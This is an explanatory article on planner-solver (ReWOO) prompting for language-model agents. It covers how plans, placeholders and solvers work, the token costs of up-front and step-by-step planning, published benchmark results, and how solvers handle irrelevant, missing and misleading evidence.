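# Planner-solver prompting: how language models use supplied plans and unreliable evidence

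## How a planner-solver prompt is put together

Planner-solver prompting has a large language model answer a question in stages. One call to the model writes a plan. Search engines, calculators or further model calls carry out the steps, and a final call writes the answer from the plan and the results. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gave the format its current shape. The name stands for "reasoning without observation", because the model writes its whole plan before any tool has returned anything. Developers of agent software still ship the paper's prompts with small changes and keep the instruction to use the collected material "with caution".

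A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. The text it is given is called the prompt, and it can contain a question, instructions, documents and worked examples, which researchers call exemplars. The model answers from the prompt and from its own knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. To get any other information, it needs a tool call. It writes a line in an agreed form, such as the name of a search engine followed by a query in square brackets. Ordinary software recognises the line, runs the search and pastes the result into a later prompt. The model receives only this text, which looks the same whether it is true or not.

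### Three roles and their placeholders

The planner is the model call that writes all the steps. It receives the question, a list of the available tools with a short description of what each is good for, and usually an exemplar. For each step, it writes a one-sentence description and then a tool call, and it assigns the call's result to a placeholder, #E1 for the first step and #E2 for the second (E stands for evidence). A later call can contain an earlier placeholder. NVIDIA's *Configure the ReWOO Agent*, a manual page for the company's agent software, gives the example of a question about the weather in New York on this date last year. Step one gets today's date from a clock tool and stores it as #E1. Step two sends the query "New York weather on #E1 last year" to a weather search. The planner can write this query without knowing the date.

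Workers carry out the steps in order. A worker can be a search engine, an encyclopedia lookup, a calculator or another language model. Before each call, the software replaces every placeholder with the result it stands for. In LangChain's *Reasoning without Observation*, a tutorial that rebuilds the method in a widely used agent library, this is a plain find-and-replace on text. The code doesn't check whether a result is true, or even whether it is of the expected kind. A ten-step plan would break the replacement because "#E10" begins with "#E1", so the solver would receive the first result followed by a zero instead of the tenth result. Xu and colleagues describe the placeholder as a store for "presumably correct evidence", but in this field "evidence" means whatever text a worker returns for a step, true or false.

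The solver is the final model call. It receives the question, the plan and the evidence for each step, and it writes the answer. It has no tools and cannot call a worker again to gather more evidence. If it rejects the evidence, it can answer from its own knowledge or abstain (decline to answer).

The main reason to plan up front is to use fewer tokens. The usual alternative is step-by-step planning, which Xu and colleagues represent by a method called ReAct. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and a tool call, waits for the result, and only then decides on the next action. The commercial models they had in mind keep no memory between calls, so each call must include the instructions, the exemplars, the question and the record of all earlier steps. Over a run of k steps, the model receives the instructions and exemplars k times, and it receives the record of step j in k − j later calls.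 For ten steps, that adds up to 45 copies of step records. With up-front planning, the solver receives each of the ten plan steps and its evidence once, the exemplars are sent once, and there are two sets of instructions, one for the planner and one for the solver. Workers that are themselves language models use additional tokens, which the paper's experiments also count. In those experiments, the method used far fewer tokens than ReAct and was no less accurate.

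The drawback of planning without intermediate results is rigidity. NVIDIA lists as a limitation that such an agent "cannot easily adapt to unexpected tool failures". A companion page, NVIDIA's *About ReWOO Agent*, presents the same property as a strength, because a planner can't get sidetracked by results it doesn't see. Both descriptions are fair, since an intermediate result can distract a model but is also what is most likely to reveal that the plan rests on a wrong assumption.

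In planner-solver prompting, the solver gets a finished plan from a separate call, sometimes from a different model, with text from other sources attached. This format is easy to confuse with a prompt that asks one model to make a plan and carry it out in the same reply. There, the model writes the plan, working and answer in one continuous text, with no outside material. It can drop a step halfway through, and any false statement in the reply comes from the model itself.

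Ordinary retrieval also brings in outside text, but without a plan. Software searches for passages that match the user's question and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers. In a planner-solver prompt, each piece of evidence appears under a sentence describing what the step was supposed to find, so a name under "Find out who made the 1989 comic book" is already labelled as the answer to that question. A retrieved passage has no such label, and this difference matters for how a false passage comes across. Much of the research on how models treat bad passages has used plain retrieval, so applying it to solvers means assuming that the label makes little difference.

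### An error that the question exposes

The exemplar in Xu and colleagues' planner prompt is a school algebra problem. Thomas, Toby and Rebecca worked a total of 157 hours in one week. Toby worked ten hours less than twice what Thomas worked, and Rebecca worked eight hours less than Toby. How many hours did Rebecca work?

If Thomas worked x hours, Toby worked 2x − 10 and Rebecca 2x − 18, for a total of 5x − 28. The total is 157, so x = 37, which means Toby worked 64 hours and Rebecca 56. The plan finds Rebecca's hours in three steps. Wolfram Alpha, an online service for symbolic mathematics, solves the equation. A language model then extracts the value of x from the output, and a calculator computes Rebecca's hours from x. The paper gives only the plan, because the example is meant to show the planner the format, but the results follow from the algebra. Now suppose the language model in step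 2 wrongly returns 39.

| Step | What the worker does | Sound run | Run with a fault in step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #E1 | Wolfram Alpha solves the equation | x = 37 | x = 37 |
| #E2 | A language model reads x from #E1 | 37 | 39 |
| #E3 | A calculator works out (2 × #E2 − 10) − 8 | 56 | 60 |

The calculator in step 3 receives 39 and correctly returns 60. But 39 is wrong, so the solver receives two false results from one mistake, and the second, 60, appears under the heading about Rebecca's hours.

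The solver could still catch the mistake because #E1 and #E2 disagree about x. Even if Wolfram Alpha had made the mistake, so that both results were 39, the solver could check that value against the question. The hours would add up to 39 + 68 + 60 = 167, ten more than the stated total. Any wrong value of x fails this test, because each extra hour for Thomas adds five hours to the total.

To catch the error, the solver has to work out Toby's 68 hours itself, because no step of the plan computes them, then add up the three figures and compare the sum with the total given in the question. It then has to solve the problem again, because giving the 60 less weight would not by itself produce the correct answer of 56.

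### An error that the question does not expose

Most search questions don't require arithmetic. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents about 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia. Answering the questions requires finding and combining information from several documents, and the dataset became one of the standard tests for methods of this kind. Xu and colleagues reproduce a complete run on one of its questions: who made the 1989 comic book whose film adaptation featured the actor Jon Polito?

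The planner wrote four steps:

1. Look up Polito on Wikipedia.
2. Ask a language model for the name of the 1989 comic book, given Polito's biography.
3. Look up the film version of that comic.
4. Ask a language model who made the comic, given the article on the film.

The biography lists *The Rocketeer* and *The Crow* side by side among Polito's films, and the worker in step 2 picked *The Rocketeer*. The software put that title into the next query, and Wikipedia returned an article that names the artist Dave Stevens as the character's creator. The worker in step 4 returned "Dave Stevens", and the solver gave the same answer.

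It is almost certainly wrong, because Stevens's Rocketeer first appeared in 1982, while *The Crow* began as a 1989 comic by James O'Barr. The mistake is understandable, since a publisher did release Rocketeer comics in 1988 and 1989, and ReAct gave the same name when Xu and colleagues ran it on this question.

Nothing in the question conflicts with "Dave Stevens", and the evidence contains only a faint hint of a problem. The article on the film mentions that Stevens sold the film rights in 1983, which is hard to reconcile with a comic from 1989, but a reader would have to be looking for the discrepancy. The name's appearance in the fourth result doesn't corroborate the third, because the worker in step 4 took the name from the result of step 3. To do better, the solver would need to know already which of Polito's films came from a 1989 comic, whereas it can check Rebecca's hours using only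 the prompt. If the solver's own knowledge has the same gap as the evidence, reading the evidence more carefully won't help.

Benchmarks score answers like these mechanically, and two scores are common in the literature. Exact match gives credit only when the reply is the same string as the reference answer, usually after software has removed differences in capitalisation and punctuation. F1, which gives partial credit, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply). If the reference is "James O'Barr" and the reply is "comic artist James O'Barr", exact match is zero, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Xu and colleagues computed F1 over characters instead of words. They also had GPT-4 judge whether an answer meant the same as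 the reference, since a reply of "CA." ought to count when the reference is "California".

### What the caution instruction covers

A caution instruction is a sentence in the prompt saying that the supplied material may be unreliable. In the published solver prompt, it comes straight after the mention of the plan and evidence: "Use them with caution since long evidence might contain irrelevant information."

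The reason given there is length, which is a real problem because a Wikipedia lookup returns a whole introduction when the step needs only one name from it. In the run in LangChain's tutorial, the task was to find the hometown of the 2024 men's Australian Open champion, and the search tool returned match reports along with headlines about a Blackburn–Wrexham football match and a Russian skater's doping ban. Those headlines are irrelevant evidence, since they have no bearing on the question but contain no false claims about the answer.

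The solver prompt in the *rewoo* module of Lagent, another library for building agents, says instead that "some of these information contain noise so you should trust them with caution". The developers don't define noise, which could mean irrelevant text, missing evidence such as an empty search result, or misleading evidence that supports a wrong answer. The verb is also "trust" rather than "use", which makes the warning about accuracy, since one can use a long and accurate article with caution. In every run, the English prompt states as fact that some of the information contains noise, even if every worker got everything right. The Chinese version in the same file says only that some of it may contain noise.

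These instructions differ because irrelevant text and false text call for different behaviour. When text is irrelevant, the solver should skip it and take the rest at face value. The solver did this in another run from Xu and colleagues. In that problem, John has 50 dollars from each of four grandparents, birds cost 20 dollars each, and the question is how many wings his birds have. The planner added an unnecessary step that computed the total cost of the birds. The result, 200 dollars, was accurate but not needed, and the solver ignored it and correctly answered 20.

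A solver that followed the published wording exactly would keep the 39 in the corrupted example, or "Dave Stevens", because both are short, directly on topic, and left over once the irrelevant text is removed. To handle false evidence, the solver has to doubt the text that answers the question most directly, find something to compare it with, and have another answer to replace it. Lagent's wording at least allows for this, but it gives the solver a reason to doubt all the evidence, including sound results, without indicating how much is bad or where.

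Xu and colleagues seem to have expected more from their sentence than its literal meaning. They report, without giving figures, that it improves overall performance, and they attribute this to the solver's ability to solve simple tasks by itself or "partially compensate for failures in the Planner or Worker". But the sentence's stated reason for caution is that evidence may be long and contain irrelevant passages, which doesn't cover a failed worker or a bad plan. Models may treat "with caution" as general permission to doubt and give little weight to the stated reason, though we can't tell from the wording alone.

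### The demand for a bare answer

Both prompts end with an instruction for the solver to give the answer directly "with no extra words". This is probably for scoring, since any extra word lowers F1 and breaks an exact match.

The request works against the caution instruction. Some models can write out their reasoning before they reply, often where the user doesn't see it. A model without this ability, such as the GPT-3.5-turbo used in most of Xu and colleagues' experiments, can work only in the reply itself. If its first token has to be the answer, it can't first write out that 39, 68 and 60 make 167, or then redo the algebra. Any checking has to happen within the computation that produces that token. A model may manage a small sum that way, but finding a fault and then solving the problem afresh is much harder. For a model that reasons before it replies, the same request restricts only the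 visible reply, and the model can still check the evidence beforehand. Results from 2023 on how solvers cope with bad evidence may therefore be a poor guide to how a current model would handle the identical prompt.

Xu and colleagues noticed that their solver sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when the plan and all the evidence were sound. They thought a better solver prompt or a simple exemplar might help. They do not mention letting the solver write out its reasoning, which would be an obvious thing to try.

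When the solver returns only an answer, the reader also can't tell where it came from. In the LangChain run about the tennis champion, the solver's reply was "San Candido, Italy", the correct birthplace of the champion, Jannik Sinner. Neither of the two search results in the tutorial's printout names the town. The prompt had asked for an answer "according to provided Evidence", but the model presumably drew on its training data instead, and a wrong town from that source would have looked the same to the reader.

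### The wording in current software

These prompts have remained in use longer than the models that Xu and colleagues wrote them for. NVIDIA's *nat.agent.rewoo_agent.prompt*, a reference page for version 1.4 of the company's NeMo Agent Toolkit, includes the published caution instruction and the instruction to give only the answer, both unchanged. An earlier version of NVIDIA's prompt also kept the paper's sentence introducing the plan and evidence, which the developers later reworded. The solver's instructions still refer to evidence "above", as in the original prompt, but NVIDIA's template now puts the plan in a separate message after the instructions.

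The planner's prompt in NVIDIA's version includes its own warning that the output of earlier tools "might contain noise". Here "noise" has another meaning, a mismatch of data types, because a step written to receive a number may get a sentence instead. The toolkit has since reached version 1.8, and NVIDIA's summary of that release does not mention the ReWOO agent.

NVIDIA's toolkit lets developers replace the solver prompt or add instructions to it. They can also choose what happens when a tool fails. By default, the software retries a failed call up to three times and then stops the run with an error. If a developer turns off the setting that stops the run, the software puts the error message into the tool's response and passes it to the next tool. In the weather example, if the clock failed, the weather search would receive a query with an error message in place of the date. The search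 might well return something, and the solver would receive it as the evidence for step two, with a warning about long passages.

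## What ReWOO and later comparisons measured

The tokens that up-front planning saves can be counted, but its effect on accuracy is harder to determine because it depends on the task, the tools and what the solver does with bad evidence.

### Counting the tokens

Let C be the number of tokens in the instructions, S in the exemplars, Q in the question and R in the record of one step. A step-by-step run of k calls reads the instructions, exemplars and question k times, along with 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 copies of step records, so the total input is:

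k(C + S + Q) + R × k(k − 1)/2

In a planner-solver run, only the planner reads the exemplars and only the solver reads the k records. If their instructions are about equally long, the total is:

2C + S + 2Q + kR

With instructions of 200 tokens, exemplars of 1,000, a question of 50 and five steps of 150 each, step-by-step planning reads 5 × 1,250 = 6,250 tokens of repeated material and 10 × 150 = 1,500 tokens of records, for a total of 7,750. The planner reads 1,250 tokens and the solver 1,000, for a total of 2,250. With ten steps, the totals are 19,250 and 3,000, because the records read in a step-by-step run grow with the square of the number of steps. The formulas slightly favor step-by-step planning because its fifth call writes the answer, so it has used only four tool results, while the planner-solver run has used five.

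Of the 5,500 tokens saved in the five-step case, 4,000 are exemplars. ReAct also used far more tokens on exemplars in Xu and colleagues' breakdown of their own token use on HotpotQA. ReAct sends its exemplars again at each step, and they have to show tool results, which can be as long as a Wikipedia page, while a planner's exemplars show only plans. A developer whose model needs no exemplars saves much less. In the five-step case, the saving would be 1,500 tokens, from 2,750 down to 1,250.

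Pricing has also changed since 2023. Providers now offer prompt caching, which stores the computation for the opening of a prompt and lowers the charge when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching mistakes in agent software, puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard rate. In the worked case, only 1,850 of the 7,750 tokens are new to the model. If the other 5,900 are charged at a tenth of the price, the total costs the same as about 2,440 full-price tokens, barely more than the planner-solver total.

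That is close to the best case for caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) gives typical minimum prompt lengths for caching of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so a 1,250-token prompt might be too short. In the paper's test, research agents had a 10,000-token system prompt, and caching cut costs by 41 to 80%, depending on the model. Raw token counts therefore overstate today's price difference, often by a lot, though caching doesn't lower the price of the text the model writes.

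### The 2023 results

Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo on six public benchmarks and on their own questions about the 2023 State of the Union address. They compared ReWOO and ReAct with two prompts that use no tools. One asks the question directly, and the other, called chain of thought, asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. In the figures below, accuracy is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged correct, and token counts are averages per question.

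| Benchmark | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | ReWOO | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
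| PhysicsQuestions (school physics) | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports Understanding | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
| State of the Union | 52.7 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO used fewer tokens than ReAct on every benchmark and was never less accurate by this measure. On HotpotQA it scored 42.4% with 1,986 tokens, against 40.8% with 9,795 for ReAct. But that difference in accuracy is only 16 questions out of 1,000, and ReAct had more exact matches (32.2% against 30.4%). The paper reports an average gain over ReAct of 4.4% "absolute" on the six public benchmarks, but the gains in the rows above average 2.6 percentage points, and 4.4% is closer to the relative gain. The paper's figure of 64% fewer tokens is correct for the pooled total, which HotpotQA dominates. The saving on individual benchmarks ranges from 24% to 80%.

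The comparison with no-tools prompting is more relevant to how a solver treats evidence. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 80.6% when asked directly and 66.6% as part of a planner-solver system that used about 31 times as many tokens. Since the solver is the same model, at least 14% of the questions must be ones it could answer alone but got wrong when given a plan and evidence. Direct prompting also scored higher on Sports Understanding (68.0% to 61.3%), and chain of thought scored higher on GSM8K (67.4% to 62.4%). Tools helped most on the State of the Union questions, whose answers were too recent for the model to have learned.

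Adding tools didn't fix this. When Xu and colleagues gave both methods more tools on HotpotQA, performance generally fell, although a Google search helped for a while. They then examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but wrongly with seven. In 17 of them, the planner had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a review site for local businesses.

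Irrelevant tools also make newer models plan worse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, added between two and ten plausible but irrelevant tools to planning tasks and had a language model judge the plans. GPT-5's rate of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its rate of correct next steps, chosen with the results so far, fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.3 percentage points on whole plans and gained 2.9 on next steps. The weaker open models' scores barely changed, but only 12 to 33% of their whole plans were correct to begin with. The test didn't execute the plans, so it doesn't measure the effect on final answers. The results fit the explanation that a planner choosing ten tools at once has ten chances to pick a bad one and can't use earlier results to correct its choices.

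### When every tool fails

Xu and colleagues also tested tool failure on HotpotQA by making every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct lost 40.8 points and fell to zero, while ReWOO lost 29.2 points and ended at 13.2%. Xu and colleagues call ReWOO relatively robust, which is true in comparison with ReAct.

A fairer baseline is the same model with no plan or evidence. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its main results report 37.8% for direct prompting, and its failure test reports 13.2% for the solver. A solver that ignored the empty evidence and used its own knowledge should have scored near 37.8%. The solver in the test scored 24.6 points lower, even though it had been told to use the evidence with caution, so it did not simply fall back on what it knew.

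The solver may not be entirely at fault. Its prompt also asks for an answer "according to provided Evidence", and a model following it literally might well decline when there is none. The paper doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers, and some users would prefer an abstention to a guess that is right 38% of the time. The caution instruction also helps little here, since it concerns long evidence and the solver had three words per step.

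In the failure test, the language-model worker also returned "No evidence found," so it could not make up for another tool's failure with its own knowledge, as often happens in such systems. One of the paper's TriviaQA runs shows this kind of recovery. The question asks who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be the Same Again" and died in a car accident in 2002. The first step looked up Melanie C on Wikipedia, but the lookup failed and returned a list of similar titles. The second step gave the question and that useless list to a language model, which named Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes from its own knowledge. The later steps then ran normally, leaving the solver little to repair, and it gave the right answer.

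ReAct collapsed for a different reason. When a tool failed, ReAct tended to try a second tool, return to the first, and keep alternating until it ran out of room. With failing tools, it used 851 more tokens per question, while ReWOO used 111 fewer.

### Causes of failure in ordinary runs

Xu and colleagues were surprised that ReWOO had done better than ReAct. To find out why, they sampled 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each method and labelled the causes of failure by hand. A run could have more than one label.

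| Cause | ReAct | ReWOO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning misled or strayed from the question | 76 | 51 |
| Wikipedia lookup found nothing pertinent | 20 | 29 |
| Run hit the 4,096-token limit | 18 | 0 |
| Sound reasoning and evidence, wrong conclusion | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous question or faulty reference answer | 17 | 17 |

Poor lookups appear more often among ReWOO's failures, and the paper shows how a reasonable plan can lead to one. The plan is to look up a person on Wikipedia, then have a language model extract the person's age from the article. If the article doesn't mention an age, the model has nothing to extract, and ReWOO doesn't revise the plan. ReAct could have tried another search, although in practice it often got stuck in loops.

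The 2023 accuracy comparison is a poor guide to current systems because 18 of the sampled ReAct runs hit the token limit, and current models accept far longer prompts. ReAct failed on 59.2% of the questions, so if the sample is typical, the limit contributed to failures on about 11 of every 100 questions. If ReAct had answered one in six of those correctly, ReWOO would have had no lead.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the caution instruction. The paper's tables include no solver without it, and no later published study seems to have tested it either. A test would need to give the same solver the same plan and evidence with and without the instruction, and score sound and faulty evidence separately, because the warning could help with one and hurt with the other. The 13.2% does show that the instruction was not enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer on its own when the evidence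 was plainly empty.

### A controlled comparison in 2026

By 2026, acting one step at a time had become the default for tool use, on the assumption that an agent has to see each result to cope with unreliable tools. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing a planner that had to write the entire plan at once with one that wrote a single action at a time, under otherwise matched conditions. Both got the same tool descriptions, the same ten worked examples and almost the same prompt, and each could make up to 30 tool calls.

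Unlike ReWOO, their up-front planner could replan. If a tool call failed, the model received the record so far and rewrote the remaining steps, up to eight times. The model wasn't run again as long as the tool calls succeeded.

Most of the questions came from four datasets about knowledge bases, which store facts as entities and the relations between them. A typical question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The plan is to look up Google and Instagram, follow the relation from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts. KQA Pro supplied 929 questions, and GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ together supplied 1,115. Another 1,000 items came from HotpotQA, with up to five unrelated questions bundled into one task. The researchers ran each setting three times with each of four models and had a language model judge the answers.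 Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of up-front planning, then that of step-by-step planning.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash | Input tokens, step-by-step ÷ up-front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6 |
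| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5 |
| Bundled HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

In 15 of the 20 pairings, the two methods score within three points of each other. Among the large gaps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15.4 points lower with step-by-step planning on GrailQA and 17.2 points lower on GraphQ, while Qwen3 scored 9.8 points higher with it on HotpotQA. The overall finding that step-by-step planning has no general advantage seems right, but it may not apply to a HotpotQA-like system built on Qwen3.

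Up-front planning always used fewer input tokens, and the reduction was largest on KQA Pro, where each call must include descriptions of 27 tools. The effect on output tokens varied by model. GPT-5-mini produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as many when planning step by step, because it reasoned afresh before every action. Otani and colleagues say the same of Gemini 3 Flash, but in their figures it produced fewer when planning step by step, as did the two models without built-in reasoning.

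Harder questions mostly hurt up-front and step-by-step planning by similar amounts. The study measured difficulty by a plan's depth (the longest chain of calls that depend on one another) and its breadth (the number of calls divided by the depth). The Google question needs four calls with a longest chain of three, so its depth is 3 and its breadth is 4/3. The researchers then fitted a regression on the log-odds of a correct answer, which for a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, an increase of one standard deviation in depth lowered the log-odds by 0.646 under up-front planning and by 0.884 under step-by-step planning. Starting from an 80% chance of a correct answer, those are falls to about 68% and 62%. This was one of the few settings where the effect of depth differed significantly between the two methods.

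### Weakened tools and repeated calls

The same researchers then changed the tools in two ways that make empty results more common. In the main experiment, if a planner's query was for "employees" and the knowledge base had only "employee_counts", the software found the nearest match. They turned off this matching for the knowledge-base questions, and for HotpotQA they cut the search from ten documents to one.

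Accuracy fell by more than five points in seven of the 20 settings with up-front planning and in nine with step-by-step planning. Gemini 3 Flash again lost much more accuracy with step-by-step planning, dropping 17.8 points on GraphQ and 19.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 7.8 and 6.5 with up-front planning. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern on HotpotQA, losing 6.7 points with up-front planning and gaining 1.4 with step-by-step planning.

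Gemini's problem was that it repeated tool calls. On HotpotQA with the ordinary tools, it made a call with identical arguments at least twice in 45.5% of step-by-step runs, compared with 5.9% of up-front runs. With the weakened search, the rates were 66.9% and 13.9%. One question was which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. When Gemini planned step by step, it kept asking about Schlesinger's occupations until it sent an identical query. When it had to rewrite the whole remaining plan after each failure, it moved on to Albert and later returned to Schlesinger with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to plan all the way to the answer leads the model to change its approach.

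This resembles the loops that Xu and colleagues saw in ReAct three years earlier, so the problem persists in some newer models. Its frequency varies by model, and it doesn't always lower scores much. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of its step-by-step HotpotQA runs, yet it scored only 1.2 points lower than it did with up-front planning and used 1.8 times as many input tokens. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 rarely repeated calls under either method.

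Otani and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found up-front planning brittle because those versions couldn't recover from a failure. That is plausible, but they didn't run an up-front planner without replanning, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the parity is due to replanning.

This kind of replanning starts only when a call fails, which on the knowledge-base tasks means that it returns no valid result. Replanning would not have started in the ReWOO run about the 1989 comic book, because every call returned something and the mistake was a wrong title that looked fine. We can therefore learn from the study about evidence that the software can recognise as missing, but very little about misleading evidence.

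### Tasks that require looking first

Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions over stable data, and Xu and colleagues had already given an example outside that scope. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent in a room with twelve shelves, five drawers, four cabinets and other furniture has to put a vase in the safe. The planner doesn't know where the vase is, so a plan written in advance has to list every place it might be, which is 26 places excluding the safe. A step-by-step agent can stop searching once it finds the vase, after 13 or 14 places on average if there is one vase and all places are equally likely.

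An agent may also have to discover its tools. *ParaAgent* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents for large tool collections, reran ReWOO as a baseline, using GPT-4.1. When agents had to fix their set of tools before starting, ReWOO completed 37.0% of tasks on the ToolBench benchmark and ReAct 34.1%, counting a task as done if either of two attempts succeeded. ReWOO's lead comes from the smallest of three task groups, which has 61 of the 765 tasks. If every task counts equally, ReWOO scores about 37.7% and ReAct 38.0%. On API-Bank, ReWOO completed six of 50 tasks (12%) and ReAct ten (20%), a difference of only four tasks. Overall, the two methods look about even under these conditions. When ReAct could look for new tools as it worked, its ToolBench score rose to 53.0%.

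*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested an intermediate design, in which models write batches of up to five actions. On ALFWorld, acting one step at a time scored 88.8 out of 100 on average, and unchecked batches scored 83.6. In an example of a batch going wrong, from a simulated science laboratory, an agent failed to put a cup in an oven because the door was closed, then switched the oven on. In the paper's own method, the model also writes down what it expects each action to do, and software stops the batch if the result doesn't match. This brought the ALFWorld score back to 88.6 with about 65% of the tokens, weighted by price. For actions with unpredictable results, such as looking around, the model writes no expectation, and the method discards any later action in the batch that isn't a search for information. Actions with unpredictable results made up between 76 and 80%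 of the actions on ALFWorld.

Zhu and colleagues also tested batches that replan only when the environment reports a failure, which is close to the rule Otani and colleagues used. In tests with one model per benchmark, this method scored 3.7 points lower than checking expectations on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on the science tasks. It used fewer tokens, but it can respond only to failures that the environment reports. In one of their picture-based tasks, a robot tried to pick up a pear that wasn't there, and the unchecked batch then sent it to the sofa empty-handed.

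## Irrelevant, missing and misleading evidence

Software can respond to a failed tool call, but many faulty results look like successful ones, so the solver has to deal with them. How it should respond depends on the fault. Suppose the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and a good search result is a passage about Tami Lynn, born in 1942 in Gert Town, New Orleans.

If the search also returns a football report, that report is irrelevant evidence. The solver should ignore it and use the passage about Lynn.

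Evidence is missing when the search returns nothing or when none of the passages contains the answer. For example, if the question is about one soul singer and the search returns five articles about others, each article is irrelevant and the evidence as a whole is missing. The solver should then abstain, or answer from its own knowledge if its instructions allow that.

Replacing "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" turns the passage into misleading evidence. It still reads fluently and concerns the song, but it names the wrong singer.

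The solver can recognise irrelevant or missing evidence just by comparing the passages with the question. This comparison doesn't expose the edited passage, which answers the question as directly as the original did. To detect the edit, the solver needs information from outside the passage, such as a second source or its own knowledge. A reader who knows that Anne Archer is an actress from Los Angeles might question the birthplace, but other readers would have no reason to doubt it.

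Missing evidence can be hard to spot. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) sorts 200 failures on HotpotQA by cause. In about 60% of them, the search had found passages about both subjects of the question, but not the passage connecting them. The evidence looked complete because it included every name in the question.

### Missing and misleading evidence in small models

The singer example comes from Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The paper introduces GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that poses the same question with evidence of different quality. It first appeared in August 2026, and the figures below come from the November revision, which changed some of them. Each prompt contains five passages, in one of four conditions:

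- **Supportive:** all five are sound passages for the question. Most questions have only one or two of these, so the benchmark repeats them.
- **Degraded:** three sound passages, plus two that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing:** five passages that lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one sound passage with the answer swapped for a wrong one, plus four that lack the answer.

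The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the others. When the evidence is misleading, any answer counts as a failure, even a correct one, because the benchmark tests whether the model detects the problem.

Setiawan took 500 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The swapping software could produce a misleading version for 330 of the HotpotQA questions and 202 of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan ran three small models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in compressed form on a single consumer graphics card. They have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

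The study compared five policies. The first tells the model to answer using only the passages and doesn't mention abstaining. The second, explicit abstention, adds that the model should abstain if the passages don't contain enough information. The third has the model reason step by step about whether the passages contain enough.

The last two policies add a second call, in which the model answers the question without any passages. In the conflict check, the system abstains if this unaided answer differs from the answer based on the passages. In the entailment check, the system passes the unaided answer to a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. It abstains if any passage contradicts the unaided answer. In both checks, the system skips the comparison when the model abstains on the second call or reports confidence below 50 out of 100.

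With explicit abstention, when the evidence was missing, the models answered at most 3% of questions and at most 1% of those that also had a misleading version. The table gives the percentage of questions with a misleading version that each model answered when the evidence was missing.

| Model | Natural Questions, missing | Natural Questions, misleading | HotpotQA, missing | HotpotQA, misleading |
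| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 | 43.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 27.9 |

When the evidence was misleading, 63% of answers repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The rest were scored as other wrong answers, which would include a reply of just "Archer" because the scoring looks for the full planted name. The models had little chance of answering correctly, since the prompt told them to use only the passages and they got only 12% of these questions right without any passages.

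The prompts also included no warning that a passage might be false. The abstention rule applies when the passages don't contain enough information, and a passage naming Anne Archer contains enough, so a model that gives her name has arguably followed its instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a rule written for missing evidence gives little protection against misleading evidence, but it doesn't test a warning like the one in the solver prompt.

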